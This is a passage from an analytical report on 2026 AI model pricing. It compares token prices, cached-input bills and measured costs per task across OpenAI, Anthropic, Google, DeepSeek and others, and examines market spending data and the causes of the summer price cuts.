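| V4-Flash, off-peak | DeepSeek | $0.22/$0.66 | $3.52 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | $0.20/$1.20 | $4.40 |
| V4-Flash, peak | DeepSeek | $0.44/$1.32 | $7.04 |
| V4-Pro, off-peak | DeepSeek | $0.66/$1.98 | $10.56 |
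| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Google | $0.75/$3.75 | $15.00 |
| V4-Pro, peak | DeepSeek | $1.32/$3.96 | $21.12 |
| GLM-5.2 | Zhipu AI | $1.40/$4.40 | $22.80 |
| Grok 4.6 | SpaceXAI | $2/$6 | $32.00 |
| Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | $2/$10 | $40.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | $2/$12 | $44.00 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | $3/$15 | $60.00 |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | $5/$25 | $100.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | $5/$30 | $110.00 |
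| Fable 5 | Anthropic | $10/$50 | $200.00 |

Sol customers were paying a promotional price of $4/$20 that day, which lowers their bill to $80, below Opus 5. Google's price for Gemini 3.7 Flash was also temporary. *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (Rolfes, 2026) lists Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 at $1.25/$4.25 in July. At that price, the same work would cost $21, about as much as on V4-Pro at peak hours.

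In mid-July the same work cost $22 on OpenAI's Luna and $1.96 on DeepSeek's V4-Flash, so Luna was 11 times as expensive. OpenAI then cut Luna's price, which left it a little over twice as expensive. After DeepSeek raised its prices in August, Luna was cheaper than V4-Flash at peak hours and only 25% more expensive off-peak.

### The bill with cached input

The next table adds 90 million cached tokens to the same workload, which makes it the long agent session from the earlier sections. It then adds 500 million, about as many as a 100-step job would reread.

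| Model | No cached input | 90 million cached | 500 million cached |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash, off-peak | $3.52 | $4.15 | $7.02 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $4.40 | $6.20 | $14.40 |
| V4-Flash, peak | $7.04 | $8.30 | $14.04 |
| V4-Pro, off-peak | $10.56 | $12.54 | $21.56 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | $15.00 | $21.75 | $52.50 |
| V4-Pro, peak | $21.12 | $25.08 | $43.12 |
| Sonnet 5 | $40.00 | $58.00 | $140.00 |
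| GPT-5.6 Terra | $44.00 | $62.00 | $144.00 |
| Kimi K3 | $60.00 | $87.00 | $210.00 |
| Opus 5 | $100.00 | $145.00 | $350.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, list price | $110.00 | $155.00 | $360.00 |
| Fable 5 | $200.00 | $290.00 | $700.00 |

These totals leave out charges for writing to the cache and assume that Gemini 3.7 Flash had the same cache-hit price as 3.8 Flash.

The cost ranking stays the same with 90 million cached tokens. Above about 200 million, V4-Pro at peak hours becomes cheaper than Gemini 3.7 Flash, and above 440 million, V4-Flash at peak hours becomes cheaper than Luna. DeepSeek's models become relatively cheaper because of its larger discount on cached input, while Kimi K3 has the usual discount and its rank doesn't change.

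### Why equal token prices can give unequal bills

Both tables assume that every model uses the same number of tokens, which can be far from true. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 both cost $10/$50, and OpenAI charges four times as much as Anthropic for cached input. Yet Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that Astra equalled Fable 5.1's score on the firm's Intelligence Index at about 40% of the cost.

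Much of the difference in cost between models comes from how long they reason before answering. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 cost $3.76 per task, 20% more than Fable 5, because it produced about 1.7 times as many output tokens. Anthropic's lower cache-hit price saved about $1.40 per task, but the extra output tokens cost more than that.

Customers can also set how long a model reasons. In Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 vs GPT-5.6 Luna*, Luna produces about 3,000 output tokens per task at its lowest effort setting and 41,000 at its highest. Token prices stay the same, but the cost rises from $0.01 to $0.18 and the score from 22 to 38.

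An agent that works in more rounds also sends more input. On a later version of the index, Sonnet 5 at high effort cost $1.79 per task and Kimi K3 cost $2.00, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 (max)とClaude Sonnet 5 (Adaptive Reasoning, High Effort)*. Sonnet 5 was only about 10% cheaper per task, though its token prices are a third lower. Output accounted for about $0.44 on Sonnet 5 and $0.72 on Kimi K3, so the remainder, mostly input, was slightly larger on Sonnet 5 despite its lower prices. Sonnet 5's tendency to work in many rounds would explain this.

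Models also split text into tokens differently. If Sonnet 5 split the workload into 10% more tokens than Terra did, its $4 advantage in the first table would disappear. However, *April 2026 model roundup* (2026) shows that Opus 4.7 cost about 11% less to use than Opus 4.6 at the same token prices, despite its less efficient tokenizer, because it needed about 35% fewer output tokens on a set of office tasks.

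Google cut the output price from $9 for Gemini 3.5 Flash to $7.50 for Gemini 3.6 Flash, and said the newer model needs 17% fewer output tokens. Together, these changes reduce spending on output for the same work by about 31% (0.83 × 7.50/9 ≈ 0.69).

The total bill falls by less because the input price did not change. According to *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*, Artificial Analysis measured a drop from $0.59 to $0.50 per task at the same score, a saving of 15%. If the whole saving came from output, output was about half of the original bill. Google also reported up to 65% fewer tokens on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, which would cut output spending there by up to 71%. PPC Land warned that a budget based on that figure assumes the best case.

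### Measured costs in July

Artificial Analysis began publishing costs per task in June, with version 4.1 of its Intelligence Index, which combined nine evaluations. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave the most weight to GDPval-AA, a set of office tasks (20%), followed by work on a computer's command line (16%) and customer service at a simulated bank (14%). The rest tested science, coding, general knowledge and the reading of long documents.

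For each evaluation, Artificial Analysis multiplies the tokens a model uses by their list prices, with cached input counted at its lower price, and divides by the number of tasks. Its *Benchmarking Methodology* specifies the developer's own API price or, if there is none, the median price across hosts. The firm averages the results using the same weights as for the score. The cost is per task attempted, whether or not the model gets it right.

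The table shows the firm's July results. "Max" and "xhigh" are the highest effort settings.

| Model and setting | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 (max) | 61 | $2.03 |
| Fable 5 (max) | 60 | $2.75 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (max) | 59 | $1.04 |
| Kimi K3 | 57 | $0.94 |
| Opus 4.8 (max) | 56 | $1.80 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 55 | $0.99 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (max) | 55 | $0.55 |
| Grok 4.5 (high) | 54 | $0.31 |
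| GLM-5.2 (max) | 51 | $0.32 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 (xhigh) | 51 | $0.26 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (max) | 51 | $0.21 |
| V4-Pro, April preview (max) | 44 | $0.04 |

Artificial Analysis (2026) pointed out that Kimi K3 cost about half as much as Opus 4.8, a model of similar ability. But it cost only 10% less than Sol, which scored two points higher. Three weeks before OpenAI cut Luna's price, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026) had already found that Luna matched or beat GLM-5.2 for less money.

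By mid-July, some US models were cheaper to use than a leading Chinese model. Artificial Analysis (2026) noted that GLM-5.2 had been the cheapest model at its level just a week before Luna and Muse Spark 1.1 undercut it. Grok 4.5 scored three points higher than GLM-5.2 for about the same cost. Grok's token prices were higher, so GLM-5.2 must have used more tokens. Only DeepSeek's model was far cheaper than the others, and it scored at least seven points lower than any of them.

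Small differences between cost estimates from different dates mean little. Artificial Analysis estimated that Fable 5 cost $3.25 per task in June, $2.75 in July and $3.14 in September, although its token prices did not change. The firm revised its method on 30 July and said the revision raised the estimates slightly but hardly changed how models compared with one another.

### Opus 5 and Kimi K3

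The Financial Times reported on 14 August, according to a summary by 华侨网, that Opus 5 and Kimi K3 were close in performance and cost per task "at corresponding settings". But at maximum effort in July, Opus 5 scored four points higher than Kimi K3 and cost more than twice as much.

Opus 5 at medium effort is close to Kimi K3 at maximum effort in both score and cost. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs Kimi K3* gives Opus 5 a score of 45 at $2.19 per task and Kimi K3 a score of 44 at $2.00, on the harder index that the firm used in the autumn. Output tokens cost about $0.72 per task for both models, because Opus 5 used 29,000 at $25 per million and Kimi K3 used 48,000 at $15 per million.

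Opus 5 also finished a task in about five minutes, compared with 18 for Kimi K3. A buyer who only needs Kimi K3's level of performance saves about 9% by using the Chinese model. At maximum effort, Opus 5 scored 51 and cost $5.86, more than twice what it cost to score six points lower.

### Luna and V4-Flash after the increase

According to the same Financial Times report, Luna performed about as well as V4-Flash but cost nearly twice as much per task. DeepSeek's price increase took effect three days later, so the comparison is out of date.

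The 60% gap that Fortune reported comes from Artificial Analysis (2026), which measured it on 31 July, at DeepSeek's old prices, and attributed much of it to DeepSeek's 98% discount on cached input.

In the firm's later comparison, which uses the new peak price, V4-Flash is no longer cheaper than Luna. At maximum effort, V4-Flash costs $0.22 per task and Luna costs $0.18. Off-peak, V4-Flash costs $0.11 for the same task, and its average over a whole week is about $0.13.

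Luna still costs less at equal quality. One setting below maximum effort, it scored 35, the same as V4-Flash, for $0.09 per task, which is less than DeepSeek charges at any hour. At maximum effort, Luna scored 38. According to *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed*, Luna was also nearly as capable as the August version of V4-Pro and cost less per task.

### Testing the developers' claims

OpenAI said in July that Luna outperformed Fable 5 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at an estimated cost per task nearly 99% lower. The cost estimate is plausible because Luna's token prices after the cut were about 98% below Fable 5's, and Luna only had to use somewhat fewer tokens to make up the difference. In Artificial Analysis' figures, Luna cost $0.21 per task before the cut, so an 80% reduction brings it to about $0.04, or 98.5% less than Fable 5's $2.75.

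The claim about performance does not extend to other work. On the Intelligence Index, Luna scored nine points below Fable 5 in July. A company whose tasks resemble Agents' Last Exam could switch to Luna and save nearly all of its model costs, but the result is weak evidence about tasks that resemble the rest of the index.

OpenAI's *The builder’s guide to GPT‑5.6* (2026) makes a similar comparison between Luna and the company's older GPT-5.5 on BrowseComp, a test of searching the web for obscure facts. GPT-5.5 scored 84.36% for $33.27, and Luna scored 84.04% for $1.33 at launch prices, which is 96% less. Luna's token prices were 80% lower than GPT-5.5's at the time, so it must also have used about a fifth as many tokens. BrowseComp evidently suits Luna unusually well. On Artificial Analysis' index, Luna scored four points lower than GPT-5.5 and cost 79% less, which is roughly the difference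 in token prices alone.

How much a customer saves by moving from Fable 5 to Opus 5, at half the price per token, depends on the work:

| Test | Opus 5 | Fable 5 | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index, July | $2.03 | $2.75 | 26% |
| AA-Briefcase, long office projects | $17.79 | $22.30 | 20% |
| CursorBench, coding | $8.23 | $17.32 | 52% |

The first row comes from Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026), the second from Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* (2026) and the third from *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. Opus 5 scored higher than Fable 5 on the first two tests and half a point lower on the third. On the office projects, Opus 5 saved much less than the price difference, so it must have used considerably more tokens than Fable 5.

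### The cost of failed attempts

Rolfes, an analyst at the financial data company PitchBook, argues that cheap models are often the most expensive ones to use because they fail more often. A model that succeeds with probability *p* needs 1/*p* attempts on average, and (1 − *p*)/*p* of those attempts fail. If each attempt costs *c* in tokens and each failure costs *F* in staff time, then:

cost per completed task = (*c* + *F*(1 − *p*)) / *p*

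Rolfes assumes that each attempt uses 60,000 input tokens and 12,000 output tokens, and that each failure costs $17 for about ten minutes of an employee's time. An attempt costs $0.60 on Opus 4.8 and about $0.13 on Muse Spark 1.1. If Opus succeeds 90% of the time and Muse Spark 75%, a completed task costs $2.56 on Opus and $5.83 on Muse Spark.

The comparison includes no Chinese models, but the formula applies to them too. At its August peak price, V4-Flash costs about $0.04 per attempt and would have to succeed 87.1% of the time to match Opus. Failures are so expensive here that an 80% price cut lowered Luna's required success rate only from 87.6% to 87.1%, and the price difference between Luna and V4-Flash hardly matters.

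The result depends on how much less reliable the cheaper model is. Rolfes calculates that if Opus succeeds 15 percentage points more often than Muse Spark, it is the better value once a failure costs more than $2.24. If the gap is five points, that threshold rises to $7.93. For a two-point gap, the formula gives a threshold of about $20.70, which is above the assumed failure cost of $17, so Muse Spark would be the better value.

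These success rates are assumptions, but they can be partly checked against Artificial Analysis' coding index, which averages how often models solve programming tasks on the first attempt. Sol scored 80 on it and Luna 75. Using those scores as success rates, with Rolfes' token counts and early August prices, Sol is cheaper than Luna only if a failure costs more than about $9.50. A wrong answer to a customer easily costs that much, but a bug that an automated test catches within seconds does not.

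The formula also assumes that a company keeps using the same model after a failure. Suppose instead that tests catch failures at no cost and the company sends only Luna's failures to Opus. Luna's first attempt costs less than $0.03. If a quarter of the tasks go to Opus at $0.67 per completed task, the average cost is $0.19, compared with $0.67 using only Opus. The tasks Luna fails are probably harder, but even if each Opus attempt solved only half of them, the average would be about $0.33.

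Rolfes also assumes that all models use the same number of tokens, which the measurements contradict, and that retries are independent. The second assumption favours cheap models, as Rolfes acknowledges, because a model that misreads a task tends to misread it again. The argument is convincing for work that people have to check by hand, but weak for drafts, internal searches and code with good tests.

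Rolfes expected the makers of reliable models to hold their prices, and wrote on 20 July that a price cut of 15% or more on a flagship model by the end of August would disprove this. OpenAI cut the price of Sol by at least 20% on 21 August, but only temporarily.

### What benchmark costs leave out

A model's cost per task depends on the benchmark, because harder tasks need more tokens. Opus 5 at maximum effort cost $2.03 per task in July and $5.86 on the harder index in the autumn. On the version that followed in late October, it cost $11.82, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5*. Anthropic charged $5/$25 throughout. These figures are therefore useful for comparing models, but not for forecasting a company's own spending.

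Changing the tests can also change which model looks like better value. GPT-6 Astra at first scored no higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it was six points ahead after Artificial Analysis revised the index in September.

Most published comparisons use maximum effort, which many customers don't need. The software around a model also affects its costs. OpenAI reported that Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the software kept the model's earlier reasoning and compressed long conversations. Sol also used about a sixth as many output tokens. A customer whose software does this badly could pay several times the benchmark cost for worse results.

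Caching also depends on the customer. Artificial Analysis applies each model's typical cache-hit rate when it calculates costs, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. One start-up quoted by OpenAI cut its uncached input by 28% just by marking which parts of a shared prompt to keep. Companies that reuse less text than the benchmark assumes would lose more savings with DeepSeek than with OpenAI, because DeepSeek's discount on cached input is larger.

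The choice of host adds another uncertainty for open-weight models, because a cheap host may run a compressed version that makes more mistakes. The cheapest host of a DeepSeek model may therefore not match DeepSeek's score. Artificial Analysis began measuring these differences in August by running the same tests through different hosts.

### Costs in late 2026

By early December, the workload of 10 million uncached input tokens and 2 million output tokens cost less on Luna's successor than at DeepSeek's lowest rate.

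| Model | Price | Bill |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10/$0.50 | $2.00 |
| Haiku 5.5, prompts up to 100,000 tokens | $0.10/$0.50 | $2.00 |
| V4.1-Flash, off-peak | $0.15/$0.60 | $2.70 |
| V4.1-Flash, peak | $0.30/$1.20 | $5.40 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, until 31 December | $0.75/$3.75 | $15.00 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | $1/$5 | $20.00 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $2/$10 | $40.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol and Sonnet 5.5 | $2/$10 | $40.00 |
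| Gemini 4 Carbon and Opus 5.5 | $4/$20 | $80.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 | $8/$40 | $160.00 |

The cheaper models also performed similarly. In early November, Artificial Analysis scored models in six professional fields. Haiku 5.5 beat the October version of V4.1-Flash in finance, law, engineering and economics, while V4.1-Flash did better in business operations and medicine. Meta then undercut Haiku 5.5 with Muse Ember. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported on 9 November that Muse Ember matched Haiku 5.5's score on the main index at a third of the cost per task.

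Kimi K3.1 Pro no longer had a price advantage over Sonnet 5.5, which scored two to eight points higher in five of the six fields and tied with it in business operations. Kimi K3.1 Pro could still cost less to use if it needed fewer tokens, but its predecessor used more tokens than Opus 5 did for similar results.

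## Market data: what buyers paid and which models they used

Buyers paid on average about two thirds less per token in late November 2026 than in late May, partly because list prices fell and partly because buyers moved to cheaper models. Chinese models held most of the top places in OpenRouter's usage ranking in August, but few of the US businesses tracked by Ramp, a corporate card company, were using them. OpenAI's revenue had stopped growing by the end of November, and Anthropic reportedly told investors that its price cuts had slowed its growth.

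### How Silicon Data's price index works

The Financial Times reported on 14 August that customers were paying almost a quarter less for the leading US models than in mid-July, according to 华侨网's *中國AI性價比「捲」哭美國巨頭 DeepSeek月之暗面等強勢打入硅谷歐洲* (2026). The figure comes from the market data company Silicon Data. Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)* describes separate daily indices for the whole market, open-weight models and closed models. The Financial Times figure covers only US models, so it probably comes from the closed-model index, which Silicon Data publishes only in its customer portal.

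Silicon Data calculates an index by averaging models' prices, weighted by each model's share of the tokens used. It collects prices and usage data from more than 20 sources, including gateways that pass requests to many developers' models. It adjusts for the balance of input and output and leaves out models without sustained use.

Suppose half of all tokens go to a model that costs $10 per million tokens and half to one that costs $1. The average price is $5.50. If both developers cut their prices by a third, the average falls to $3.67. If neither cuts its price but the expensive model's share drops from 50% to 30%, the average falls to $3.70. We therefore can't tell from the index alone whether developers cut prices or buyers shifted to cheaper models.

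### Lower prices or cheaper models

The whole-market index nearly doubled between its launch in December 2025 and its peak in May, then fell by more than two thirds.

| Date (2026) | Price per million tokens | Fall from peak |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | $2.07 | |
| Early July | About $1.67 | Almost 20% |
| 31 August | $0.97 | 53% |
| Around 21 October | About $0.95 | 54% |
| 14 November | $0.79 | 62% |
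| 21 November | $0.65 | 69% |

The July and October prices follow from the percentages in 李's *AI Token支出指数跌近20%，用户边际付费意愿或现降温迹象* and Phillips's *The AI boom has a new complication* (2026). The August reading, a record low at the time, comes from 财联社's *Token支出指数，自峰值已腰斩* (2026). The index must have recovered a little after that, because Phillips described it as falling below $1 in the days before 22 October.

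List prices explain little of the index's movement before August. OpenAI and Anthropic did not raise the price of any existing model in the spring, so the rise must have come largely from customers adopting more expensive ones. The index then fell by almost 20% before OpenAI made its first cut on 30 July. *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the trading firm Citadel Securities attributed the early decline to a split between frontier AI, which a few tech-heavy companies could afford, and the "everyday" AI that everyone else used.

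Both causes were present by the autumn. Steve Hou, Silicon Data's head of research, told Phillips that customers were sending work to open models instead of frontier ones, and that the AI companies were releasing each new generation at a lower price.

Chris Clark, the chief operating officer of OpenRouter, pointed to agents, which reread a lot of cached text at a low price. On Sonnet 5, 10 million tokens of new input and 2 million of output cost $40, an average of $3.33 per million. If an agent also rereads 90 million cached tokens, the bill rises to $58 but the average drops to $0.57 per million.

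Ramp's index covers only what businesses pay OpenAI and Anthropic, so customers switching to DeepSeek do not directly lower it. By late October it was still 48% below its February peak of $1.22, according to Phillips, so prices can evidently fall that far without any move to Chinese models.

Roytburg reports that between 1 August and 9 September, the average price fell by 38% at OpenAI, to $0.48, and by 22% at Anthropic, to $0.90. OpenAI's cuts to Luna and Terra took effect before that period. Its discount on Sol took effect during the period, but a cut of 20% on input and a third on output could not have lowered the average by 38% even if customers had used only Sol. Anthropic's only price cut in those weeks was in the cache-hit price of the new Fable 5.1.

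Most of the decline at both companies must therefore have come from customers choosing cheaper models or reusing more text. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* supports the first explanation. The share of tokens going to Opus, Fable and Sol fell from a peak of 53% in August to 45% in early September, while use of Terra and Sonnet grew. Some companies had set a cheaper model as the default for all their staff.

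Price cuts can also affect which models customers use. OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80%, which gave customers a reason to move work from Sol to Luna, and each customer who did so further lowered the average price paid.

### Tokens and spending on OpenRouter

Chinese developers made eight of the ten models that processed the most tokens on OpenRouter over the month to August, according to Liu. The other two were American, but neither was from OpenAI or Google. Both companies had dropped out of the top ten by weekly volume, according to the economic data site MacroMicro. But Chinese models attracted the largest share of spending in only seven of nearly 30 task categories.

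The price difference explains how both can be true. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) used data from OpenRouter and Microsoft's cloud to show that open models cost 90% less than equally intelligent closed models. If Chinese models cost a tenth as much as US models and process 80% of the tokens, they account for only 29% of spending. They would have to process over 91% of the tokens to account for more than half.

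By that measure, leading in seven categories is a better result than it sounds. An expensive Chinese model such as Kimi K3 could lead with a smaller share of the tokens, but the top models on OpenRouter were much cheaper than Kimi K3. In the week of 10 August, six models accounted for 80% of the volume at an average of $0.50 per million tokens, according to the investor Tunguz. Fable 5 costs $20 per million at list price, assuming three input tokens for each output token.

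Neither of Liu's figures measures market share. A top-ten ranking leaves out the use of every other model, and a count of categories gives a small category the same weight as programming. DeepSeek's growth is easier to interpret. Its share of use on OpenRouter rose from around 9% in January to nearly 20%, according to WNYC's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models*.

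The biggest change in spending on OpenRouter was between two US companies. Developers there spent more on Anthropic's models than on OpenAI's for 133 weeks in a row, until OpenAI took the lead in the week of 7 September, according to *硅谷最牛兄妹档还在讲着最昂贵的故事，但中国大模型已把价格打到冰点* (陈, 2026).

OpenRouter's figures cover developers who pay by the token and can change models by editing a few lines of configuration. 陈 notes that large companies switch more slowly because they have to repeat security reviews and rewrite their workflows. The figures leave out ChatGPT and Claude subscribers, companies that buy directly from a developer, and customers of the big cloud platforms. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that those platforms brought in more than 40% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in the second quarter. The ranking also misses some use of Chinese models, such as GLM-5.2 run on a user's own server.

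Other gateways attract different customers. At Vercel, a web hosting company that runs one, open-weight models processed just over a third of all tokens in July, at about a seventh of the price of frontier models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together still had 53%. Spending through Vercel's gateway rose by 74% from May to July while the number of tokens doubled, so the average price per token fell by 13%. A quarter of customers cut their costs by more than 30%, but another quarter paid at least 20% more.

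### What US businesses spent on Claude in July

Ramp estimates US businesses' AI use from the bills of 70,000 companies that use its cards. In July, Willison (2026) published Ramp's breakdown of Anthropic spending by model. The listed shares add up to 63%. The other 37% is probably spending that Ramp could not assign to a model, such as subscriptions. The last column shows the shares recalculated without it.

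| Model | Share of Anthropic spending | Share of listed spending |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 28.0% | 44% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 13% |
| Fable 5 | 8.0% | 13% |
| Opus 4.6 | 6.9% | 11% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.6% | 6% |
| Opus 5 | 3.5% | 6% |
| Four older models | 4.7% | 7% |

About three quarters of the listed spending went to models older than Fable 5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. Many businesses evidently did not switch models as soon as a better or cheaper one appeared. Buyers spent less than half as much on Sonnet 5 as on Sonnet 4.6, although Sonnet 5 cost a third less per token.

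Opus 5's share is misleadingly low because Anthropic released the model on 24 July. If businesses had spent on it at the same daily rate all month, its share would have been close to 14%, well above Fable 5's. Opus 5 overtook Fable 5 in business spending in the weeks after its release, according to the Financial Times article *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users*.

Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* gives a slightly different figure for Fable 5, 11.4% of the money that businesses spent on Anthropic's models over about a month. It interprets this as evidence of a limit on what businesses will pay for better performance. Price is a plausible reason for the low share, since OpenAI's Sol cost about half as much and accounted for 23% of spending on OpenAI's models. But Anthropic had suspended access to Fable 5 from 12 June to 1 July because of US export controls, so some customers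 may have been reluctant to rely on it.

Fable 5 made up 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic, and they paid about 1.9 times as much per token for it as for the average Claude model. Anthropic's average price was about $1.15 per million tokens at the start of August, so businesses paid roughly $2.20 for Fable 5, far below its list price of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. They must have been using it mainly for work with a lot of cached text, like the long agent session from the earlier sections, which costs $2.84 per million tokens on Fable 5.

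Ramp's customers are not a random sample of US businesses. The model-level figures in its letter come from companies that use its tool for managing token spending. Ramp says these companies are somewhat more tech-oriented than its usual sample, so the real use of Fable 5 was probably lower. Purchases of Claude through Amazon or Google may appear only as part of a cloud bill. A few companies also have a large effect on the totals, because the top 1% of customers account for about 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's business revenue.

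Most of the price changes came at the very end of July or later, so the July data is too early to show how customers responded to them.

Ramp's data suggest much less use of Chinese models than OpenRouter's ranking does. In August, only 3.6% of businesses, or 6.4% of those that paid for AI, used platforms that offer open-weight models. Ramp says the share using the open-weight models themselves is probably lower, because the platforms also sell access to closed ones. Buyers like OpenRouter's are therefore rare among Ramp's customers. Ramp cannot see companies that download a model and run it themselves, but given its figures, a large shift to Chinese models among ordinary US businesses is unlikely.

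### Customers' reports

The food delivery company DoorDash and the home rental company Airbnb said they had begun using Chinese models to control costs, according to 华侨网. This doesn't establish how much either company uses them, though Airbnb described its use as "limited".

Li Jianian, the Los Angeles entrepreneur who moved some coding work to GLM-5.2, told Liu that "there's no need to use the most expensive model for everything." Li runs the model on a local server and pays for hardware and electricity instead of tokens. Anthropic loses some revenue as a result, but Zhipu doesn't gain any, and token price indexes don't record the work.

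In Liu's other example, by contrast, the Chengdu video creator switched to OpenAI's Codex after Anthropic blocked their account again, even though Chinese models were cheaper and easier to get.

Other customers tried to save money by dividing work between models or switching from one US company to another. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, estimated that building a web browser would cost a little over $10,000 with GPT-5.5 alone. Dividing the work between Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Cursor's own model, Composer, cost $1,339, as ChinaTechNews reported in *maxxing puts OpenAI and Anthropic IPOs at risk* (2026). Cursor sells Composer, so it had an interest in showing a large saving. It also acknowledged in March that it built Composer 2 on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5, so part of the saving may come from a Chinese model. Willison moved a demonstration website from Google's Flash-Lite to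 OpenAI's Luna on the day OpenAI cut Luna's price.

Augusto Marietti, who runs the software company Kong, told Axios in July that use of open-weight models had surged over the previous quarter because flagship models were "too expensive". Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, said that cheaper models could cost up to 50 times less for routine work.

Individual cases can show that a cheaper model is good enough for a particular job and how much it saves, but not how common this is. Reporters writing about switching look for companies that have switched, and a business that tries GLM-5.2 and returns to Claude rarely makes the news. Cursor's estimate is useful because it gives both costs for the same job. The statements from DoorDash and Airbnb show that large US companies were willing to use Chinese models.

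### Sellers' revenue and losses

OpenAI's revenue was about $10 billion in the third quarter, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. Its costs on that measure were about $21 billion. OpenAI would still have made a loss if it had charged twice as much for everything and lost no customers, so the summer's price cuts cannot be the main reason for the loss.

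Annualized revenue, which projects a company's recent revenue over a full year, gives a more current picture. OpenAI's was just over $40 billion in August, up 35% since the start of the quarter, according to *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users*, which attributed the growth to the launch of GPT-5.6. By the end of November it was about $50 billion, roughly unchanged in two months, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fortune covered in December. OpenAI said it was "rapidly growing".

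Anthropic was growing faster in the summer. Its annualized revenue rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July, according to Willison, citing the Financial Times. The prospectus for its stock listing shows second-quarter revenue of $11.5 billion, more than twice its $4.59 billion in revenue for all of 2025, according to 陈. It had made an adjusted profit for two quarters in a row, after an operating loss of $8.06 billion in 2025.

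Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenues are not directly comparable. Anthropic counts sales through cloud platforms in full and records the platforms' share as a selling expense. Axios reported in October that a widely quoted $70 billion figure for OpenAI had included partners' sales in the same way, so the later $50 billion figure does not mean that OpenAI's revenue fell.

OpenAI and Anthropic grew quickly before most of the price cuts, and growth in business spending on their models slowed afterwards. In *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, Ramp's lead economist, Kharazian (2026), reported that businesses in Ramp's data spent only 2.1% more on OpenAI's tokens in October than in September, and 0.5% more on Anthropic's. Kharazian also reported that the average price per token had fallen by 21% in a month. If spending hardly changed while the price fell that much, businesses must have used over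 a quarter more tokens.

Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, attributes the sharp slowdown in AI spending to the price cuts. Kharazian told Phillips that the companies using AI the most were slowing their spending the fastest. Ramp's October figures fit this poorly. The median spending of the top 1% of firms rose 9% that month to $10,200 per employee, after a drop in August that Ramp thought might partly reflect summer holidays.

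SnipVote's *Ramp data shows AI spending stalling just as Anthropic nears its IPO* (2026), a machine-written summary of a TechCrunch article, reports that Anthropic, in its own filing, put the effect of price cuts on revenue growth at about $600 million. If that figure covers a single quarter, it equals about 5% of Anthropic's second-quarter revenue. The summary does not give the period or indicate whether the estimate accounts for the extra use that lower prices brought in.

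A seller can still gain from lower prices if customers buy enough extra tokens. After the July cut, OpenAI had to sell five times as many Luna tokens to earn the same revenue from the model. Serving the extra tokens also requires more chips, and Phillips reports that AI chip rental prices had risen during the year while token prices fell.

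## Whether Chinese competition caused the price cuts

Chinese competition probably contributed to OpenAI's 80% cut to Luna's price, the deepest cut of the summer, but it explains the other changes less well. OpenAI's published savings were large enough to pay for the Terra cut. Anthropic cancelled its planned price increase for Sonnet 5 11 days after OpenAI's cuts, when DeepSeek was preparing to raise its own prices.

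### Four possible causes

Reporters and analysts have offered four explanations, and each predicts a different pattern of price cuts.

| Explanation | Where prices should fall most | When they should fall |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese competition | Models that a cheaper Chinese model can replace | After a strong Chinese release or price cut |
| Competition among US developers | Models that another US company matches | After a US rival's release or price cut |
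| Lower running costs | Models that became cheaper to run, roughly in line with the saving | After an engineering improvement |
| Customers' resistance to rising bills | Models that make up most of customers' bills | After customers cap their spending |

Several of these explanations can be true at once. Lower running costs make a price cut affordable, but a company without rivals could keep much of the saving as profit. Companies also have more reason to respond to customers' complaints when those customers can switch to a competitor.

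### What the companies said

OpenAI said on 30 July that it was "passing those gains on to customers", referring to savings from more efficient models and systems. OpenAI and Anthropic gave similar reasons for the cheaper models they released on 22 September. Anthropic said that Opus 5.5 needed less computing than Opus 5 (Woolf, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*). OpenAI credited better caching and inference (Nolan, 2026, *What AI slowdown?*, Fortune).

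Anthropic gave no reason for keeping Sonnet 5 at $2/$10. A person familiar with the company told the Financial Times that Opus 5 cost less than Fable 5 because of how Anthropic structures its model range, not because of competitors. The source is anonymous, but the claim is plausible because Anthropic had charged $5/$25 for every Opus model since Opus 4.5.

The companies' silence about China is only weak evidence that Chinese competition didn't cause the cuts. Both companies were preparing to sell shares, and investors would rather hear that costs have fallen than that a rival has forced prices down.

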